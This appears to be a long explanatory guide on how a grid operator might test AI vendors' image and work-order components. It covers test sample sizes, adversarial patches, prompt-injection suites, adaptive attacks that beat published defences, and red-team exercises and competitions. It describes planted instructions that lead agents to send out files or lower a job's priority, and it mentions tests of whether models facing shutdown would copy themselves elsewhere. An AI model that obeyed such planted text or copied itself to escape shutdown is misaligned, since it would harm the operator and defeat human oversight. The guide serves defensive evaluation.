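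After a failure, the vendor will want to adjust the model and repeat the test. A model that misses 5% of damage has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt. If the vendor submits ten versions that are no better, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Versions of one model usually miss many of the same photographs, so the actual chance would be lower. But this calculation assumes that the vendor learns nothing from its failures.

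The vendor may learn a lot from the test results. Suppose the model misses ten of 124 damaged insulators and the operator sends the vendor those ten photographs. The vendor adds them to the training data, and the next version catches all 124 but may still miss about 8% of the damage in service. If the operator shares only the score, the vendor learns about the test set more slowly. Even without seeing the photographs, it can change one thing at a time, resubmit, and keep whatever raises the score, including changes that help only on these 124.

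The best remedy is to draw a fresh random test set for every attempt. The operator can show the vendor the photographs the model missed, which the vendor needs to see, but it should then retire the whole set. If it removed only the ten missed photographs, the unchanged model would pass with a perfect score, because it had already caught the remaining 114. Replacing the ten with new photographs hardly helps, since those 114 would still be in the test.

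New examples of damage are scarce, so the contract should also limit the number of attempts and could make the vendor pay for labelling after the first attempt. If the operator allows three attempts and wants to keep the total risk at 5%, it can assign a third of that risk to each attempt, which increases the no-miss test from 59 cases to 80.

If the operator has to reuse the same 80 cases, it should tell the vendor only "pass" or "fail". A vendor that learns only that each version failed could have chosen all three versions in advance, so the 5% limit still holds. If the vendor saw exact scores, it could choose its next version based on them, and the limit would no longer hold. Vendors will rightly complain that they can't fix a model when all they're told is "fail", so they'll have to use the practice set for diagnosis.

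### Failures too rare to test for

By the same arithmetic, showing that a failure is very rare can take more test cases than an operator could ever collect. Neither of the operator's components needs an extremely low failure rate, because people check their work. Suppose a vendor offers a third component that decides by itself whether to switch a line back on after a fault. A wrong decision could electrocute a repair crew, so the operator will tolerate no more than one in 100,000. The zero-failure formula requires about 299,600 decisions without a dangerous error, which would take about 6,000 years on a network that needs 50 such decisions a year.

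Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out a more extreme case at NASA. They took a requirement typical of aircraft control, a failure probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) for a ten-hour flight. The mean time to failure is then

10 hours / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. To show with 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement, the tester would need about three times as much running time with no failures.

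The requirement isn't absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that one catastrophic failure per billion hours still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. They also show how little a clean record proves. For someone with no other knowledge of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

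t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000.

Fixing faults during the test doesn't get around this. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Retraining a model to remove one error may add others, so the count of failure-free test cases has to start again.

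Computers have become much faster since 1993, and a simulator could now run 300,000 switching decisions in a short time. Butler and Finelli's figures show that a system may be testable if it acts rarely and testers can run it quickly. If it received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, their billion-to-one requirement would take 1.32 years of testing instead of a million. But they add that someone has to check whether each answer is right, which can take far longer than running the program. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that simulation has made long tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers can be trusted completely. An error in either that hides one dangerous decision in 10,000 would make the whole test useless for a limit of one in 100,000.

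### What can stand in for more testing

A vendor may also offer its methods and record as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini agree that such evidence counts, and they calculate how much. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed on the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the next product still has a one-in-ten chance of falling short. The calculation assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

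Expert judgement has the same weakness. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect such judgement to remain part of safety arguments because claims about safety are rarely certain. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the switching component makes fewer than one dangerous error in 100,000 decisions. The remaining 1% of doubt doesn't rule out any higher error rate. In the worst case, the component always fails if the expert is wrong, so the overall chance of a dangerous error on any given decision is about 1%, a thousand times the limit.

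Separate safeguards are more promising, but only if they fail independently. Suppose the image model misses 5% of damage, and an engineer who looks through the unflagged photographs misses 10%. If the engineer's misses are unrelated to the model's, both miss only 0.5% of the damage, or ten insulators a year. But both will struggle with blurred photographs. If the engineer overlooks half of what the model missed, 50 damaged insulators a year get past both. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two AI models trained on similar photographs may well also fail together.

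The most practical answer is to restrict what the component can do, so that nobody needs to prove an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to use separate safety mechanisms. In their 2011 paper, they object to readers who treated such figures as a universal limit, because what testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

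Engineers disagree about whether to use failure probabilities for software at all. Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers they respect think the numbers encourage self-delusion and would rather demand better engineering practice. The aviation standard of the time similarly set no numerical requirement for software errors, because no method could support one. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) counters that engineers can quantify reliability in at least some cases, and that those who merely follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk.

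The switching component is probably one of those cases. The operator could add an interlock, a simple device that keeps the line dead while a crew's earthing clamps are attached. If a tester operates the interlock 2,995 times without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 operations. To reach one in 100,000 overall, the AI component then needs to make a dangerous error less than once in 100 decisions, and 299 decisions without one would support that. At 50 decisions a year, the operator may already have that many in its records. The interlock has to sense the clamps directly, because if it takes its information from the same database as the AI component, one wrong entry can defeat both.

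## Testing with curated adversarial inputs

The sample sizes calculated so far apply to inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker chooses the input, so the operator also needs a set of test cases picked or built because they are likely to make the component fail. The choice of cases depends on who might attack and how.

### Who could change what the component reads

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For the operator's two components, it might start like this:

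| Who | What they can change | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with access to the image files in transit | Any pixel of any photograph | Damage on a chosen line goes unrepaired |
| Someone who can reach a tower | A small area that the camera sees | The same, at one tower |
| An inspection contractor | Its own photographs | Poor or skipped inspections go unnoticed |
| A maintenance contractor | The text of its own work orders | Its jobs move up the queue |
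| An outsider whose email staff paste into a work order | A paragraph or two | Details of the network, or a delayed repair |

A contractor who sends the assistant text every week might attack it to be paid sooner, a more ordinary motive than the sabotage most people imagine.

The threat model also shows where testing the model is pointless. Someone who controls the whole image file can replace the picture of a cracked insulator with last year's picture of the same insulator intact, and even a perfect model would pass it. The operator needs cameras that digitally sign each file, so it can detect any later change. Signatures don't help against a dishonest inspection contractor, who can photograph the wrong tower.

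The attacker's knowledge of the model also matters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the model's weights, those who see its confidence scores, and those who see only its final output. A maintenance contractor sees little more than whether its jobs get scheduled. But if the vendor built the assistant on a model that anyone can download, the contractor could practise attacks on a copy.

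### Fog, blur and misspelling

An image model can receive bad photographs even when nobody is attacking it, and a common-corruption test set measures how well it handles them. Testers use a program to add fog, blur, sensor noise or compression to labelled photographs at several strengths. Applying four disturbances at three strengths to one photograph each of 300 damaged insulators gives the operator 3,600 test photographs with no new labelling, although they still show only 300 different insulators. Engineers should look at a sample of the strongest versions, because the test isn't fair if a person can no longer see the crack.

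Artificial fog may not look much like real fog, so the set should include some real bad-weather photographs. *Power Line Aerial Image Restoration under Adverse Weather* (2024) presents datasets for this kind of image, which could supplement the operator's archive.

The operator can weight these results by how often each disturbance occurs. If 5% of its photographs are foggy, and fog cuts the catch rate from 95% to 70%, the model misses about 25 more damaged insulators a year. Engineers could inspect the foggy photographs themselves.

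To test the assistant, a program can add typing errors and abbreviations to ordinary work orders and remove punctuation. It must leave circuit names unchanged, because changing "circuit B" to "circuit V" changes the correct answer.

### The worst small change to a photograph

A deliberate attack on an image looks for the most harmful change within a limit:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

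Here x is the photograph, y the correct answer, f the model and δ the change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is the limit on it. Researchers often set ε at 8/255, so each value on the usual 0-to-255 scale may change by up to 8. People rarely notice such a change.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after the attack. The true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured figure, because a better attack might find harmful changes that this one missed.

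RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests image models against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The figures below come from its April 2026 standings and from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed 186 models from the site.

| Models and images | Limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 10 kinds of object | 8/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
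| Top-ranked model, 10 kinds of object | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Top-ranked model, 100 kinds of object | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| Average of 30 robust models, 1,000 kinds of object | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The ordinary model gets almost 95% of clean images right but none of the attacked ones. An insulator model would probably do about as badly on attacked images unless its vendor had trained it on them, which is how most of the robust models were made. The field isn't moving fast, since the top-ranked model for 10 kinds of object dates from 2024.

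Robust accuracy depends on the attack. One model on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 71.3% against AutoAttack, then 64.2% when testers added attacks built on a related model. *RobustBench* welcomes such tests because developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one model kept 48.4% accuracy under a simpler attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack, with the same 1,000 images and the same limit on changes to each image. A vendor that reports robust accuracy should therefore name the attack and the limit on changes to each input.

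Robust training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Bunzel compared the 30 models in the table's last row with ordinary models of the same design and found that the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average. If the insulator model's catch rate fell that much, it would miss 170 more damaged insulators a year, which is more than most attackers would want to hide. Bunzel's comparison measured object recognition, not damage detection, so the actual drop could be quite different, but the operator should ask for both figures before it demands a robust model. It may decide to spend the money on signing the files instead.

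### Patterns on a tower

An attacker who attaches a printed pattern to a tower can change a small area as much as they like. They don't control the angle, distance or light, so the pattern p has to work on average across many views t:

maximise the average over t of L(f(x with p as seen from t), y)

A good score against small changes to the whole image is no evidence that a model resists such patches, because a patch changes every pixel it covers by more than the limit ε.

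The operator can hang damaged insulators in its training yard, attach adversarial patches to them and photograph them with the usual drone. Patches that researchers designed for other models are easy to try but may not work on this one. A laboratory with access to the delivered model can design more effective ones. The test should also include plain stickers of the same size. If a plain yellow sticker makes the model miss a crack, the operator has an ordinary accuracy problem that maintenance labels could trigger by accident.

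### Building a prompt-injection suite

AgentDojo is a widely used test suite for planted instructions, or prompt injection, that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how the suite combines harmless tasks with planted instructions in more than 900 ways. A typical case asks the AI to summarise some emails, one of which contains an instruction to send files to a stranger. A program then checks whether the AI sent the files, regardless of what it wrote about them.

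The operator can build its own suite the same way. Each case starts with a harmless task, such as drafting a maintenance request from a real work order. Testers then plant an instruction where an attacker could put it, perhaps in a pasted email. The instruction has a goal that a program can check, such as changing the priority from "urgent" to "routine". The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve their goal. Testers should also run every work order without the planted text, because the assistant may sometimes get the priority wrong even without an attack.

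Finally, the suite has to check that the assistant is still useful. A filter that rejects every work order containing an email would stop most of these attacks, but it would also block much of the operator's maintenance. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half.

A planner would notice some attacks. In the competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, an attack usually counted only if the AI's final answer gave the user no hint of it. The operator could record separately whether the AI's draft reveals the attack, since a phrase like "as instructed, priority lowered" gives the planner a chance to catch it.

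An average success rate can hide the attacks that matter most. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, NIST's AI centre, covers five planted tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the success rate and possible damage varied widely between tasks. The operator should set separate limits for attacks that lower a priority and attacks that send network details to an outsider.

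CAISI also tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose to 80%. A maintenance contractor that sends 40 work orders a week gets 40 tries at an attack. If each try independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works in a given week is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

### Why a fixed set goes out of date

Once a set of attacks is public, developers train their models and filters on it. Both may learn to recognise the wording of those attacks and still fail against a new one. An adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence under test, gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could do.

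Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Ma and colleagues later tested ten defences against a weaker attacker, which had six rounds to improve each planted instruction and learned only how often each version worked.

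| Defence | What it does | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Filters incoming text | 13% | 33% | Ma and colleagues |
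| DRIFT | Restricts actions, with an AI judge | 3% | 6% | Ma and colleagues |

The two studies used different models and attackers, so their rows aren't comparable. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, however much computing that took. They fed PIGuard's own confidence scores back to the attacking program, and the filter let through 71% of attacks. Ma and colleagues' attacker is closer to a contractor with a subscription to a good language model, but it still got past a filter that had a perfect score on the fixed set. Their results here come from GPT-4o mini, an old model, and the rates were lower on some newer ones.

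PIGuard's results also depended on how the user worded the request. It let through 17% of adaptive attacks when the user spelled out the whole task, but 54% when the user told the AI to do whatever a document said. The operator should therefore test with the requests its planners actually type. "Draft a request from this work order" is probably safer than "deal with everything in this inbox".

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left AI agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat one attack many times. The operator should count different methods, since 500 rewordings of one trick are closer to one test case than to 500.

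The source of the attacks also matters. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed models in their study. A vendor using one of those closed models could block all 95 without having any defence of its own. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was less likely. A buyer should therefore look for recent attacks that have beaten strong models. The organisers reran the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and again in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

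### Which defences hold up better

The newest models resist planted instructions far better than those in most of these studies. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In another test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results for the later Opus 5.5 on every prompt-injection test it covers. OpenAI also considers its latest models to have saturated the common robustness tests, and *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI that OpenAI trained to find new attacks.

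This result is encouraging, but a buyer should still test the product. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, finding no successful attacks would show only that fewer than 2.3% succeed, with 95% confidence. The scenarios also tested Anthropic's software, and the vendor's may handle text differently. For the older Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

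Some defences limit what an AI can do, so they don't need to recognise an attack. Progent restricts the tools the AI may use for each task. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues measured a rate of 7.7%. CaMeL tracks where information came from and keeps untrusted text from triggering important actions. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective defence overall, but it also disrupted ordinary work the most on four of their five models.

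Ordinary program code can help prevent leaks too. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups by trying to extract secrets from the models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When a program checked each answer before the user saw it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

Such measures would protect the network operator well against data theft. The assistant doesn't need to send email, so the vendor can remove that ability. A false priority is harder to stop, because the assistant is supposed to take the priority from the work order, which the attacker may have written. The operator could have a program compare the priority with the fault code and alert a planner when the two don't match.

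### What a certificate guarantees

For images, researchers can sometimes prove that no change within a stated limit will alter the model's answer. The best-known method for large images is randomised smoothing. Other researchers proposed it, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) tightened its guarantees in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A program makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original photograph only slightly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change an answer that has a clear majority.

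The guarantee holds for any change smaller than the radius

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B is the probability that it gets the second most common answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, where each colour value is on a scale from 0 to 1.

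Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model marks all 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph as damaged. By the same formula as for a test with no misses, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.9931. With only two possible answers, p_B is at most 0.0069, and R is about 1.23. An attacker who spread a change of that size evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour image would change each colour value by less than one step out of 255. The certificate doesn't cover a sticker that turns a 10-by-10-pixel area from black to white, because that change has a size of √300, or about 17.3, which is 14 times the radius.

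The certificate doesn't cover fog or a rotated camera either, unless the change is smaller than R. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary Gaussian noise gives guarantees only for changes measured by the L2 norm, though researchers have developed other kinds of noise for other limits. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a model that confidently passes a cracked insulator can get a certificate for that wrong answer.

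Cohen and colleagues' model was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49% of images from ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs. Heavy noise may also hide a hairline crack. Since the guarantee applies to the majority vote, the operator would have to keep using the vote after deployment. With 1,000 copies per photograph, this would require 200 million model runs a year.

### Setting the thresholds

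An acceptance threshold for attacks should name the attacks, the number of attempts and the harm that counts. For the operator's components, the thresholds might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Test | To pass |
|---|---|
| 300 damaged insulators with added fog, blur or noise | Catches at least 90% under each disturbance at moderate strength |
| The same 300 with worst-case changes up to 4/255, if files are unsigned | Catches at least 60% under AutoAttack and under one attack made for this model |
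| 60 damaged insulators with patches in the training yard | Misses no more than three |
| 300 planted instructions to send data out, ten tries each | None succeeds |
| 300 planted instructions to change a priority, ten tries each | No more than six succeed even once |
| 500 ordinary work orders with all defences on | At least 450 correct drafts |

As with its other test cases, the operator should keep some attack methods secret and use fresh ones for a retest. It should also write some attacks specifically for the assistant it is buying. CAISI and its British counterpart did this with an AI agent built on a 2024 Claude model, developing attacks on one random group of tasks and trying them on another. The new attacks raised the success rate to 81%, from 11% for the best existing attack.

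A failure on a fixed set is strong evidence against the product, because it shows that a known method can fool it. A pass is much weaker evidence, because a real attacker will write new attacks. If none of 300 planted instructions works, the earlier formula puts the success rate below 1% only for attacks drawn at random from the same collection. The set also will not expose a trigger that someone has planted in the model, unless a test case happens to contain it.

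Fixed sets are cheap to run, so the operator can use one to screen bidders and reserve the expensive adaptive attacks, and any open-ended search by people, for the finalist. The acceptance certificate should then give the date of the set and the exact version and settings of the assistant that passed, because calling the assistant "resistant to prompt injection" would claim more than has been tested.

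## What a red-team exercise shows

After choosing a finalist, the operator can hire a red team to spend days or weeks trying to make the product do something harmful. The results are harder to interpret than a benchmark score because they depend on who the attackers were, what access they had and when they stopped.

### From commission to retest

Microsoft's AI red team had run more than 80 exercises on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, advise starting from the harm that could occur and working back to the ways someone could cause it. The brief for the operator's assistant should therefore begin with forbidden outcomes:

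- A draft leaves out a safety note that was in the work order.
- An urgent job gets a lower priority.
- Details of the network end up in a document that an outsider receives.
- The assistant requests work that nobody ordered.

The brief also specifies the exact version and settings to test, the systems the team may touch, and whether it may try to fool the planners as well as the software. Microsoft's testers play ordinary users as well as attackers, because a product can do harm without anyone intending it. The operator's team should also spend some time acting as a hurried planner who pastes in a whole email thread.

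The operator then decides how much access to give the red team. A team with only the product has roughly the same access as a contractor. If it can also send text straight to the model, it can find out whether the model or the vendor's software stopped an attack. With the weights, it can compute the most damaging input. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple handwritten attacks often work as well as computed ones, and most commercial products don't expose their weights. For the assistant, product access plus a copy of its instructions is probably enough. A patient attacker could work out much of what those instructions contain, and providing a copy avoids paying the team by the hour to do the same.

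The team needs a planner as well as people who can attack language models, because a security specialist may not notice that a draft isolates the wrong circuit. It also needs someone who tests ordinary software. In one Microsoft exercise, a team that attacked only the model would have missed an outdated video-processing component that let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file.

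The red team's independence also matters. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, point out that a developer's own team may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it often have no power to stop the release. A buyer is better placed because it can hire outsiders, pay them the same whatever they find, and refuse to sign the contract.

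Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises, most of them by AI companies. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept attacking the same weak spot because harmful answers were easy to get there. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release. The operator can't spend months on testing, but it can divide its hours among the forbidden outcomes in advance. Four people working for two weeks have 320 hours, or 80 for each outcome. They should log every attempt, including the failures, so that the operator can calculate a success rate.

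The operator should also settle the severity scale before the first attempt, so that nobody can argue a finding down afterwards. For the assistant, it might look like this:

| Severity | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A draft omits the warning about a live circuit, and nothing in it looks wrong | No acceptance until a retest confirms the fix |
| High | The assistant puts network details into a document for a contractor | The same, unless the operator can remove the ability that made this possible |
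| Medium | A contractor moves its routine job up the queue | Acceptance with an automatic check and a deadline for the fix |
| Low | The assistant obeys a planted instruction to change the draft's layout | The operator records it and looks for worse variants |

The team should repeat each successful attack, perhaps 20 times, because many work only some of the time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition on the same models, some of the attacks failed.

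The vendor then writes the fixes. The quickest fix is often a filter that blocks the wording the team used, and whoever wrote the filter will naturally test it with that wording. Someone else should therefore do the retest, repeating the original attack, trying new ones with the same aim, and running ordinary work orders to check that the fix hasn't broken anything.

The number of times to retry an attack after a fix depends on how often it worked before. If it succeeded 30% of the time, there is only about a 3% chance of ten failures in a row without a real improvement. If it succeeded 5% of the time, that chance is about 60%, and the retest needs 59 attempts to bring the chance of all of them failing below 5%.

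### What a vendor's report must contain

The vendor may offer a report on a red-team exercise of its own. In only half of the cases that Feffer and colleagues studied did the organisers publish examples of harmful behaviour, and none gave the full cost. The researchers want every report to state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set beforehand, what fixes followed, and what other evaluations the product has had. A buyer who intends to rely on the report needs more detail:

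- the product's version, settings and safeguards, and the dates of the exercise;
- the forbidden outcomes, including important ones that the team didn't try to cause;
- who the testers were, who paid them and what access they had;
- the hours and attempts spent on each outcome, and what counts as an attempt;
- the successes, their severity, and how often each attack worked when repeated;
- the fixes, the results of the retest, and who carried it out.

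A red-team success rate can depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing the AI's responses, submitted 67,634 of these attempts for judging. Of those submitted, 8,648 succeeded. A vendor could truthfully report a success rate of 3.2% of all attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

Vendors have good reason not to publish working attacks. Barrett, Newman and colleagues accept in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) that developers may leave security details out of public documents, especially if auditors or similar bodies can see them. The operator can ask to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor refuses, the public version is evidence of little more than that an exercise took place. A report that lists a dozen flaws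 with their fixes and retests is more convincing than one that lists none.

### Nothing found in 500 attempts

Suppose the team tries 500 times to make the assistant leak network details and never succeeds. The zero-failure formula gives a 95% confidence upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%, on the success rate of similar attempts. At that limit, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 such attempts is 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%. A contractor that sends 40 work orders a week could make 1,000 attempts in 25 weeks.

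The true rate may be much lower than 0.6%, or even zero. The table shows how likely a clean exercise is at several rates.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 500 attempts all fail | Chance that at least one of 1,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 5% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 63% |
| 0.03% | 86% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 10% |

A model can be insecure even when very few attacks on it succeed. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed attacks on Crucible, a public site where people practise breaking language models. On the site's hardest task, only 0.03% of 55,201 attempts worked, yet 14 of the 311 people who tried it succeeded. On another task, one user's program first succeeded on its 614th attempt, so a red team that stopped after 500 would have reported no successful attacks.

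The calculation also treats the 500 attempts as independent. If the team tried 20 methods in 25 wordings each, and results for the same method have a correlation of 0.5, then by the earlier formula for related cases the 500 attempts are equivalent to about 38 independent ones. The upper bound on the success rate then rises from 0.6% to about 7.5%.

A more serious problem is that real attackers don't use the team's mix of methods. Suppose 490 of the 500 attempts used methods that never work on this assistant, and the other ten used a method that works 20% of the time. The team has about an 11% chance of finding nothing. The average success rate across its mix is 0.4%, so the 0.6% bound is correct. But an attacker who discovers the method that works will use it every time and succeed with one work order in five.

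Finding a widely effective attack method can depend on a single person. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, one participant wrote all 63 attacks in the most widely effective group. These attacks worked, with minimal changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person hadn't entered, several models might have looked safer than they were.

A system can also pass a red-team exercise for reasons unrelated to security. Reflection tested whether models facing a shutdown would copy themselves elsewhere, and several scored zero because they never noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. The operator's assistant could similarly pass if the testers planted their instructions at the bottom of long work orders and the vendor's software cut that part off, because the model would never receive them. A contractor who put the same text at the top might still succeed.

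The operator can't assume that a clean red-team result from this year will still hold next year, because attackers' tools improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) finds that more capable models make better automated attackers.

### Two competitions with thousands of attacks

Public competitions bring in far more attackers than a buyer could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the largest one held up to then, which ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents, which are language models that can use tools. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. One agent acted as a medical clerk that must not reveal other patients' records. An AI system judged the attacks, and government experts could review appeals.

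Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, across all the target behaviours. Success rates per user session were higher, at 27.1% for attacks that participants planted in outside data and 5.7% for attacks typed straight into the chat. The rate for planted attacks is relevant to the operator's assistant because it reads outside data throughout the day.

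Zou and colleagues then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, two of which hadn't been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks caused between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so a beginner would do much worse. The best current models are also far more resistant than those of early 2025.

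Among the attacks that CAISI studied, those that worked against resistant models usually worked against weaker ones too. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. If two bidders have built their assistants on one developer's models, the operator should try each successful attack on both. If an attack later forces the operator to stop using the winner, the runner-up may be a poor fallback because it may have the same weakness.

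Dziemian and colleagues' competition, published in March 2026, had 464 participants and 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. The researchers reran 44 of the attacks on Opus 4.5 against each of the other models, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

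Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. A contractor attacking the operator's assistant would know less. The researchers therefore regard their success rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange and warn against using them to measure security in real use. The ranking of the models stayed largely stable during the competition, so it's probably more useful to a buyer than the rates.

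### Is it security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. All six exercises they studied uncovered problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and it was often hard to tell whether the developers had dealt with the problems adequately. The researchers also reviewed 104 papers and found the term applied to everything from crowdworkers typing prompts to algorithms that search for harmful images. A vendor that has done almost anything of the kind can therefore say it has red-teamed its product. The study relies on what companies published, so some may have done more than they disclosed.

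Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most teams attack the model and neglect the system and the people around it. They want red-teaming to start with the first idea for a product, continue until its retirement, and form part of a wider programme of testing and evaluation. They also want someone to track each finding and verify that its fix caused no new problems.

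At the network operator, such a team would first ask whether the planners need an assistant at all. It would also ask what happens when one planner has 200 drafts to approve in a day. This discussion takes an afternoon and might reveal a more likely cause of an accident than prompt injection. But the paper is a proposal and doesn't report any exercises run this way. It also concedes that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, partly because a model's behaviour varies from run to run.

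Defenders of red-teaming point to flaws that developers have fixed. After Microsoft's team found the video flaw, the product's developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. Microsoft also put its Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it, and they don't promise complete security. They are describing their employer's products, though, and they present five case studies but no total of the flaws found or fixed.

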